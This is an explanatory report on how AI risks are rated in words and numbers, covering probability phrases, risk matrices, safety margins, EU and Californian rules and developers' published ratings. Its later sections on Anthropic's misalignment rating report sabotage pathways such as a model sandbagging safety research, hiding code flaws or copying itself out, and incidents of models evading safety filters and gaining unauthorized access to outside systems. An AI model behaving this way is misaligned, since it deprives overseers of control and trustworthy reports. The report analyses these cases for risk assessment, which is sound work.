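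The last question has some official backing. Under the European Commission's code of practice, a developer who judges a model's risks acceptable must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold, and must update its report if one of them occurs.

### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose two experts tell the election authority that a campaign of fake accounts is very unlikely to change the winner. The first has studied 50 similar campaigns, none of which changed a result. By the rule of three, that record supports a probability below about 6%. The second has no data but believes that voters ignore strangers. The authority could plan around the first answer, but it would want to investigate the second or keep some precautions in case that answer is wrong.

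The IPCC keeps confidence separate from likelihood. Authors choose one of five confidence levels by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and expert agreement as low, medium or high. For likelihood, they use a scale that gives each phrase, such as "likely", a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
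| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

An AI risk assessor can't simply copy this scale, partly because its lowest category is too broad. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion, so it can't show whether a risk meets a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

Every phrase on the scale also stands for a numerical range. An assessor who rejects a number as too uncertain and then writes "unlikely" is still claiming that the probability is below 33%. Under the IPCC's ladder of answers, authors with weak evidence avoid this by reporting only a direction or a description. In the election example, an assessor might call it virtually certain that someone will run fake accounts, but give no likelihood for a changed result.

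### How people read the phrases

Budescu, Broomell and Por tested the IPCC's probability phrases on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability the IPCC meant in each. One group had no guide to the phrases, and a second could click a button to open the IPCC's table. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

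| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate without a printed range | Median estimate with a printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" could mean less than 70%. The table behind the button helped only a little. When Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers for the lowest and highest values that "very likely" could mean, 6% of those with the table gave a range that fitted the IPCC's definition, compared with 3% of those without it.

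Printing the range beside the phrase worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's limits, down from 53%. Volunteers who saw narrower printed ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves.

To get enough negative phrases for the experiment, the researchers reworded four sentences. Some became double negatives, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue", which may have confused people. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

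*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a larger study with similar results, based on almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, the lead researcher's university, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and printing the numerical range with the phrase doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. Printing the range also made the phrases' meanings more alike across languages. That matters for AI models sold worldwide, because in *Lost in translation?* Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did.

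Budescu also suggests redefining the phrases to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues based new limits on how Americans use the phrases, then checked them against British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new limits, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most answers still fell outside the new limits, so an assessor should not rely on a phrase alone.

The wording of a likelihood can also change how confident experts seem. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 UK residents read a scientist's forecast that began either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both groups took the phrase to mean a probability of about 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared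 with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". In another experiment, readers also thought a temperature forecast was based on weaker evidence when it used "unlikely". For a rainfall forecast, the difference was not statistically significant.

In a role-playing experiment reported in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020), positive phrases for low probabilities led to more cautious choices than negative ones. "There is a small chance that" is therefore probably a better way to introduce a rare but severe AI harm than "it is unlikely that". A separate sentence can then state how confident the assessors are.

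None of these experiments involved ratings without a probability behind them. For such ratings, the closest equivalent to a printed numerical range is the tier's definition, such as "dangerous: only one proven safeguard remains". It seems sensible to print the definition beside the tier's name each time, but researchers would have to test whether readers then understand the rating.

### Risk matrices

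A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood classes along one side and severity classes along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually shown as a colour. Caputo and colleagues use a risk matrix to illustrate their tiers, although they want every class to correspond to a measured quantity.

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In his example, probability and severity each range from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The rating is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high.

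Now suppose that the more likely hazards are less severe, so that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. Three such hazards could be:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |

The matrix rates A lowest, although its expected harm is the greatest. The same thing happens with any other hazards on this line. If $p$ is the probability, the expected harm is

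$$p\,(0.75 - p)$$

The risk equals 0.125 when $p$ is 0.25 or 0.5. It is larger between those values, where the matrix gives a low rating, and smaller outside them, where the matrix gives a medium rating. Every "medium" hazard is therefore a smaller risk than every "low" one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than using the matrix. AI harms may well follow a similar pattern, ranging from frequent small frauds to rare catastrophes.

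Defenders of matrices can reply that few real sets of hazards fall so exactly on a line where the matrix misranks them, and that a matrix does better when likelihood and severity rise together. They can also reply that expected harm is the wrong standard, as Kaplan and Garrick argued. A manager who gives extra weight to severity may want C above A. But the same manager would also want A above B, and the matrix ranks B above A.

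Cox also proposed conditions that a matrix should meet. One is that every risk in the top class must be larger than every risk in the bottom class. Unfortunately, this means that no cell that extends down to zero probability can have the top rating, because it includes risks that are practically nil. "Human extinction, extremely unlikely" could then be in the top class only if the assessor gives "extremely unlikely" a minimum probability above zero.

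A more practical repair is to make each class a fixed multiple of the one below. Suppose that each class of likelihood and severity spans a factor of ten, and that the rating $r$ is the sum of the two class numbers. With suitable units, the expected harm then satisfies

$$10^{r} \le \text{probability} \times \text{severity} < 10^{r+2}$$

A risk rated two points higher than another is therefore always at least as large, but a risk rated one point higher may be smaller by a factor of less than ten. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths (0.1 expected deaths) gets a higher rating than a 9 in 10,000 chance of 900 deaths (0.81 expected deaths). Because the repair limits these errors but doesn't remove them, the assessor should publish the two class numbers as well as the colour.

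Neither repair helps when nobody knows which likelihood class a harm belongs in. The assessor should then mark every cell the harm could occupy. If the marks fill the whole row, the matrix shows only how severe the harm is, and the assessor should state that in words.

#### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government publishes a matrix of this kind in its National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a serious but plausible version of the event. They then place that scenario on a grid with five classes of likelihood and five of impact. In the 2023 edition, the likelihood classes are divided at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The impact score combines deaths, economic losses and several other kinds of damage.

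The classes have numerical limits, but the method is only semi-quantitative because much of the evidence is judgement. To judge how likely an attack is, for example, officials consider the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The attack's resulting position looks as exact as a flood's, although the flood's may be based on a century of records.

The register is a useful model for AI because it describes the scenario first, which makes clear what harm the rating refers to. Its outer classes are less suitable because the lowest likelihood class has no lower limit and the highest impact class begins at just over 1,000 deaths. A cyber attack that killed 1,500 people and a loss of control over AI that killed everyone could therefore be in the same cell.

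### Safety margins

Even with clearly defined tiers, a developer needs a safety margin in case it has placed a model in the wrong one. Caputo and colleagues want larger margins in higher tiers, and stronger proof from anyone who wants to reduce those margins.

The European Commission's code makes a margin part of every decision on whether a risk is acceptable. It must take into account the limitations, changes and uncertainties of three things:

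- the risk sources, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, or a poor record of similar assessments;
- the safeguards, which attackers might disable or get around.

The code doesn't say how large the margin should be, and an error factor can set it only if someone has estimated the error. When nobody has, the developer's own record is one substitute. Suppose that a developer must add safeguards before a model scores 60 on a persuasion test, and that outside testers have checked five of its earlier models. They got scores 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 points higher than the developer did. Suppose also that better prompts and tools typically add 2 points a month, and that the next assessment is six months away. These figures are invented. The margin for the first two kinds of uncertainty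 would be

$$12 + (2 \times 6) = 24$$

and the developer would have to act at a score of 36 instead of 60.

Five past errors are little evidence for setting a margin. If the next model resembles the earlier ones, there is a 1 in 6 chance that its error will be the largest of the six and so exceed the margin. Reducing this chance to 1 in 20 would take 19 earlier models. A new kind of model may not follow the same pattern, which is another reason to set a larger margin than the record suggests.

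A test score cannot show whether a model's safeguards will hold. The assessor can instead assume that the strongest safeguard fails and rate the model on those that remain, an approach borrowed from old nuclear reactor rules.

If there is no record, choosing a margin means judging whether it would be worse to delay a safe model or release a dangerous one. A regulator could set a default in advance, such as treating every model as one tier higher than its test results suggest, and allow a smaller margin for developers who provide evidence to support it. This default would place unnecessary restrictions on some harmless models.

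The margin also has to be visible. If testers, risk modellers and managers each double an estimate without telling one another, the final figure is eight times the original, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from evidence. Under the code, developers should include details of their margins in the report they send to regulators. Stating the rating both with and without the margin would show how much the margin changes it.

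### A model statement

Suppose that a developer has assessed a new AI model for the election harm. It could publish this:

> The model poses a moderate risk to elections. We have robust safeguards and will continue to monitor the situation.

The table sets out a clearer statement about the same model, using the four tiers from the scenario method. The details are invented.

| | Clear statement | What the vague statement conceals |
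|---|---|---|
| Rating | Dangerous, the third of four tiers: the model is persuasive in realistic trials, and only one proven safeguard counts. Two have passed independent tests, but we assume that the stronger one fails. Without this margin, the rating would be "risky". | How many levels there are, what "moderate" means and whether it includes a margin |
| Harm | A covert campaign that uses the model changes who wins a national election. | Whether the risk is a changed winner, a lower turnout or a loss of trust |
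| Period | The six months from release to our next assessment, in which three countries hold national elections. | Whether the rating covers the next vote |
| Comparison | The risk is higher than with our previous model. We do not know how much higher. | Whether the new model makes any difference |
| Evidence | Networks of fake accounts: observed. Persuasion: tested. A changed national result: argued. | That nobody has seen the final step happen |
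| Confidence | High that the model can change opinions in a conversation. Low that this would change who wins. | That the developer is sure of one part and unsure of the other |
| Assumptions | The race is close, nobody steals the model, and platforms keep their present moderation staff. | That the rating depends on other organizations |
| Omissions | False claims about the vote count, and chatbots that openly favour a candidate. | That the assessment covers only some of the ways to interfere |
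| What would change the rating | If either safeguard fails a later test, the model moves to the top tier. If a third one passes, it moves down to "risky". | What to watch for |
| What we will do | Only customers whose identity we have checked may use the model to send messages in bulk. | Whether the rating has any consequences |

The clear statement doesn't give a probability that an election result would change, but outsiders can still show that it is wrong. A researcher could defeat one of the safeguards, or find that the previous model was just as persuasive. Hardly any event would contradict the vague statement. If a campaign did change an election, the developer could reply that calling the risk moderate had never ruled this out.

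Few people will read ten rows, and a journalist may quote only the word "dangerous", so the developer should also write a short version that states the harm, the period and the confidence together: "For the next six months, we rate this model as dangerous, the third of four levels, because a covert campaign could use it to persuade voters and we count on only one proven safeguard. We have low confidence that such a campaign would change who wins."

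## What do AI developers and regulators do now?

Developers of the most advanced AI models already combine scenarios, capability tests and verbal ratings, and the law allows this. The European Union requires developers to estimate every systemic risk but lets them do so in words. California defines a catastrophe in numbers but sets no limit on how likely one may be. Under these rules, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can publish its risk ratings in words. In August 2026, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low".

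### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Regulators presume that developers meet this duty if they follow the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. When the code came out in July 2025, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called this presumption a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support by then, and Meta had refused to sign.

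Four of the code's measures determine how a developer rates a risk.

| Measure | What the developer must do | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Write scenarios for each systemic risk | How many, and in how much detail |
| 3.3 | Model the risk with state-of-the-art methods, building on those scenarios | Which methods are state of the art |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm | Whether to use numbers, words or a mixture |
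| 4.1 | Define measurable risk tiers by the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached, and use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable | Where each tier begins, and how much risk is acceptable |

CSET points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they have to do so in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

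Measure 3.4 gives three examples of an estimate: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a range of percentages with a range of losses in euros. Some of these are much more informative than others. If a developer believes that a harm has a 1% to 10% chance of happening and would cost €1 billion to €5 billion, the expected loss is between €10 million and €500 million. The developer could report those ranges, "unlikely" and "high", or just "moderate", and all three formats are accepted. The code has no test for when a number is too uncertain to use, so a developer may withhold a good number or rely on a poor one.

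The measure also requires a probability in some form for every systemic risk, including loss of control. A developer who thinks nobody can estimate this probability may be tempted to write "unlikely", but that is still a claim about the probability. The code also allows "other adequate formats", so the developer could arguably mark several likelihood classes or report only whether the risk has increased.

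Other parts of the code address uncertainty more fully. Developers must add a safety margin to each decision and estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any of their existing ones. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with other developers, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.4 does not require this for the risk estimate itself, so the code, read literally, is stricter about uncertainty in when a capability will arrive than in how much harm it could do.

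### What counts as state of the art?

The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. This definition doesn't identify a method. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo from the same Oxford institute that published *Risk Tiers*, tried to fill the gap. They argue that developers' own practice cannot settle the matter, and that the wider community of experts should. They propose three criteria:

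- **Availability:** developers can actually adopt the method now.
- **Proportionality:** its effectiveness justifies the burden.
- **Verifiability:** outsiders can check the claims made for it.

The Future Society, a think tank that co-wrote the memo, adds in its summary (2026) that an uncertain or elevated risk can justify a more demanding method even at greater cost.

SaferAI's method for estimating cyber risk would do well on two of these criteria because the modellers have published it in enough detail for others to follow. Its proportionality is harder to judge because it takes a lot of experts' time and its results are not yet reliable enough for decisions. The criteria apply to methods rather than individual estimates, and even the best available method could produce an estimate too uncertain to use for a particular harm. A regulator would therefore need a separate test of whether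 an estimate is precise enough to use.

The memo proposes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, look for gaps in current practice and accept evidence from anyone. The office would decide which methods qualify, with help from a panel of independent scientists, and keep a register of those it approves. Leaving the decision to the AI Office makes sense because some of the memo's signatories have their own methods to promote. Papadatos worked on SaferAI's method and Wisakanto on the source-based workbook. Five months after the memo, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

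This has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that have applied since 2 August 2025. An official who thinks a "moderate" rating is baseless would need to show that the developer's methods fall short of the state of the art, which is difficult without an official account of what that is. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter also asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

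Officials and signatories also meet in a joint taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. According to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 covered how information on the real-world use of models could supplement tests done before release. Such information would be most useful for the later steps of a scenario. For example, a developer can test whether a model is persuasive before releasing it, but has to observe real use to learn whether voters reply to strangers' messages.

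### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

The severity threshold is therefore fairly exact, but "foreseeable and material" has no numerical definition. One developer could regard a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an incident as immaterial, while another could regard a 1 in 100,000 chance as material. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates across incidents. Two thousand separate ransomware attacks that each destroyed $1 million of property would do $2 billion of damage, but presumably none would count. A changed election result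 would not count either, because it need not injure anyone or damage property.

The definition is more useful for sorting scenarios than for rating them. An assessor can ask whether a scenario could end in more than 50 deaths without knowing how likely it is, much as aviation engineers classify software by the worst effect of its failure. Jackson and colleagues compare the law to New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and report critical incidents. They see such laws as part of a shift towards measurable risk thresholds, though California's law has a measurable threshold only for severity and not yet for likelihood.

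### How companies set their thresholds

Jackson and colleagues describe companies' published thresholds as largely qualitative, based on what a model can do, or both. They give the example of "meaningful uplift" in creating biological weapons, which identifies a danger but doesn't specify how much help counts as meaningful.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm numerically, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it assigns models to its two levels, "High" and "Critical", by capability, and does not require an estimate of how likely the harm is. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk as a precaution, although it lacked definitive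 evidence that the model had reached that level.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests intended to alert it before a model reaches such a level. The alert works like a safety margin against errors in measuring the capability, but not against errors in judging how much harm the capability would cause.

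A capability threshold can be much more exact than "meaningful uplift". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the European code and the Californian law, sets a testable threshold for one tier, which covers models that can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR chose this level because such a model would make sophisticated attacks much easier, but it does not estimate the resulting damage. It also warns that the safeguards it lists may not be enough for the tier.

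### Anthropic's thresholds and tests

Anthropic uses both capabilities and scenarios to assess risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds for weapons and for automated research. With each new model, it publishes a system card that describes the model's tests and safeguards. From time to time, it also publishes a Risk Report that covers all its models.

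Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) gives many exact figures for capabilities but rates the risks in words. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two tests of planning the laboratory work needed to obtain a virus, where Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. But Anthropic described the risk that someone with a basic scientific education could use the model to make a known chemical or biological weapon as "low but still not negligible".

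Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed the threshold for helping with known weapons. Despite this uncertainty, it treated Opus 5 as having passed and applied the corresponding safeguards.

Anthropic used a different argument to decide that Opus 5 was below the threshold for new kinds of weapon. Opus 5 scored about as well on the automated tests as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, and sometimes slightly better, so Anthropic relied on other evidence, including an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to a particular target. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up part of the goal, and the other delivered none because it got stuck checking its own work.

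Two failures are weak evidence that Opus 5 cannot do the task. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, the reasoning behind the rule of three shows that two failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 78%. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that no sensible user would watch the model waste eight hours without stepping in, and argued that what matters is how much a skilled user could get out of it. Anthropic presented the experiment as an illustration and acknowledged that it had not run such experiments at scale.

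Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives an example of a failed measurement of persuasion. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. With its training to refuse harmful requests removed, the model reached the range for the second tier of harmful manipulation in a test of running an influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for it to tell them apart, and because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

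Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but neither shows that the model is below the tier. Anthropic could have treated the model as having reached the tier, as it did for known weapons, though the added safeguards might have been unnecessary. It could also have used the scenario method to find out which steps of a campaign the model can complete against real people, and which safeguards would remain.

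### The misalignment rating

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will act against human intentions in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe, usually called "alignment risk" in its cards. It assesses this risk through scenarios. One of its 2026 risk reports covers eight "pathways" that it identified. In one, a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. In others, it hides weaknesses in code, corrupts the training data of later models, copies itself out of the company or distorts decisions inside a government. This approach is close to what the Oxford memo recommended for harms that nobody can quantify.

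The first of these ratings came from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The wording has changed since then.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 (Bowman and colleagues) | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Very low but not negligible |
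| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Very low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Low rather than very low |

"Very low" therefore covered several levels of risk. According to Mowshowitz, the full wording for Opus 5 was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The card's summary includes only "very low", so someone who read just the summary would not have learned that Anthropic thought the risk was higher than for those earlier models.

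Anthropic rated Opus 5 by comparing it with a model it had already assessed. It had rated the risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low, and found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. Comparing risks is often easier than estimating one from scratch, which is why American nuclear regulators kept using their reactor study to compare designs after they stopped trusting its totals. But any mistake in the original assessment carries over to every model compared with it. Small increases can also add up unnoticed. If five releases in a row each raised the risk by half, the risk would end up 7.6 times as high as it started, and if "very low" covered a tenfold range, the label might never change.

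The summaries of the July and September cards print no range of probabilities beside "very low" or "low". They would be hard to add, because the rating concerns a contribution to a later disaster. Anthropic describes the danger as misaligned actions that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model takes such an action, and that the action would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The model then adds

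$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000, to the chance of catastrophe. A reader who sees only "very low" can't tell whether it refers to the 1 in 1,000 or the 1 in 100,000.

The July card does include one frequency, from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Opus 5. Fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. The figure describes a propensity, so it is evidence about a risk source. The number of attempts also depends on how much the model is used. At that rate, 100 million responses could include up to 10,000 attempts.

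### From "very low" to "low"

Six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case in August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In mid-August, Anthropic published a Risk Report that cited these incidents and raised the misalignment rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

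In the September card, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. It also wrote in the Risk Report that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. So the company seems to have kept roughly the same best guess and changed the rating because it trusted that guess less. The incidents caused the uncertainty, but they were also new evidence of how the models behave, which makes it hard to maintain The Next Web's conclusion that uncertainty rather than new evidence changed the rating.

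Raising a rating in this way can be justified mathematically. Suppose the estimate is lognormal and its error factor grows from 10 to 30 while the median stays the same. The mean then rises from 2.7 to 8.5 times the median, so the expected harm roughly triples. An assessor who rates risk by expected harm should therefore raise the rating when uncertainty grows. However, one word now covers both the level of risk and the confidence in it, which a rating of "very low, with less confidence than in July" would have kept separate.

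The new rating in the August report should also apply to Opus 5, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, because a Risk Report covers all the company's models at the time. The Opus 5 card still lists the rating as "very low", so anyone who wants a model's current rating has to check the latest Risk Report as well as the card.

According to a post on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after finding an eleven-month gap in the filters that are supposed to block dangerous requests. This change did not result from the unauthorized access. The risk rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the blogger thought Anthropic was less sure of it because its best tests had become saturated.

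The incidents also showed that the record behind earlier ratings was incomplete. A lack of known incidents supports a low rating only if developers have searched the record thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases. It later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't know about this case when it rated that model's risk as very low in February.

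### What outsiders could check

Outside reviewers have examined some of these ratings. METR independently reviewed the 2025 pilot report. In September 2026, METR's tests supported Anthropic's rating for automated research, but the summary of the September card mentions no outside support for the misalignment rating. Mowshowitz, in a review of the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), welcomed it because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. In judging it favourably, he assumed that the company had not silently left out the worst.

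The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, was more critical in a letter to Anthropic. The company had assured Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour in the first three incidents. His office replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic has since said it was preparing transcripts to share with METR, which would let at least one outside organization examine the behaviour. Testing Anthropic's claim would also require running the same tasks with the safeguards on. Anthropic told Casar it had run follow-up experiments, but his office complained that the company had provided very little information about the results.

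European law does not always require developers to publish such evidence. Under the code, developers send their full risk assessments to the AI Office, but CSET notes that they only have to publish summaries when a model could be riskier than others already on the market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. Researchers and election authorities may therefore see a rating of "low" with little of the reasoning that the AI Office receives.

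## Is a scenario with a verbal rating better than an uncertain number?

When Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", readers could tell that the assessment had worsened, but not by how much. A numerical estimate would have shown the size of the change, but only if it were reliable. People who favour numbers think that even a rough estimate improves decisions. Critics think it can make decisions worse, because people may mistake a precise-looking guess for a measurement.

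### What numbers are good for

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, give four reasons to put numbers on at least some AI risks. Numbers make it easier to compare scenarios with each other and with the benefits of a technology. They help identify the step in a scenario that AI makes much easier, where a safeguard would do the most good. With numbers, researchers can also see which uncertainty to reduce next, and assessors can state how confident they are in each estimate.

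The more uncertain two risk estimates are, the less reliably they show which scenario is worse. Suppose the median estimate of yearly damage is $10 million for one scenario and $30 million for another, and both estimates are lognormal with independent errors. If the error factors are 2, the $10 million scenario has a 3% chance of being the worse one. If they are 10, roughly as in SaferAI's ransomware model, the chance is 29%. Even then, a risk manager who dealt with the $30 million scenario first would probably be right, whereas two ratings of "moderate" would not have helped them choose.

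Finding the critical step is harder. SaferAI's model suggests that criminals without AI find it harder to gain administrator rights than to spread through a network, and that with the AI of 2025, spreading becomes the harder step. This reversal would be useful for a defender to know about, but it may not be real, because with AI, the simulated experts' range for the chance of spreading lies entirely inside their wider range for the chance of gaining those rights. The model also didn't identify one urgent research question, since its four main parameters contributed similar amounts of uncertainty.

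Assessors can express confidence in words, as the IPCC does, but numbers make it possible to check whether that confidence was justified. If an assessor gives 90% ranges for 50 quantities that are later measured, about 45 of the ranges should contain the measured value. Nobody can run that check on "high confidence" unless the assessor has defined the term.

Touzet and colleagues' claim that scenarios without estimates cannot support trade-offs is true of only some decisions. A developer doesn't need a probability to choose a safeguard that costs less than another and blocks every route the other blocks. But a developer who can afford to work on only one of two harms, election interference or ransomware, needs to know roughly how they compare.

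A decision about a safeguard implies a number even if the risk is only rated in words. Suppose a developer refuses to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard against a $1 billion loss. If money is the only consideration, the developer is acting as if the safeguard would lower the yearly chance of that loss by less than two percentage points. Writing this figure down at least lets others dispute it.

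### What forecasters lose by rounding

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean the odds were favourable and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) measured how much such vagueness reduces the accuracy of forecasts. It used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

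They scored each forecast by its squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of a broad category and scored it again, using scales with two, three and seven categories. The two-category scale corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The three-category scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-category scale to the probability phrases recommended to American intelligence analysts.

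| Forecasters | Median increase in error with seven categories | With three | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Part of the superforecasters' large loss comes from the arithmetic of rounding. Someone who gives an event a 99% chance and is right has an error of 0.0001. Rounding to two categories turns that forecast into 75% and raises its error to 0.0625. The superforecasters' median error was 0.032 before rounding, so using two categories was bound to make it much worse.

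The seven-category column may matter most for AI risk ratings. With seven well-defined categories, even the best forecasters lost less than 2% of their accuracy at the median, so much of the loss comes from having too few categories rather than from using categories at all. A developer that uses three risk levels could recover some of that accuracy by adding more levels.

But using words probably loses more accuracy than the table suggests. Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to exact midpoints, while a reader who sees only "likely" has to guess what probability it means. They also did not ask anyone to forecast in words, so the study does not show whether people think better or worse when they do.

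The ability to make fine distinctions did not depend on education or mathematical skill once the researchers accounted for overall accuracy. It increased with practice and with a one-hour course in probabilistic reasoning. AI risk assessors could take such a course, but they would get much less practice at forecasts whose results they can check.

#### Rare events

The tournament's forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, but an assessor of AI risk may have to look decades ahead and consider events with no precedent.

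The results for the most extreme forecasts, those below about 14% or above about 86%, are mixed. Rounding them into seven equal categories raised the superforecasters' median error by 32%. For forecasters as a whole, it lowered the median error by 0.5% but raised the average error by 3.4%. Under a different scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved both the median and the average score for the whole group, evidently because many people's extreme forecasts were too extreme.

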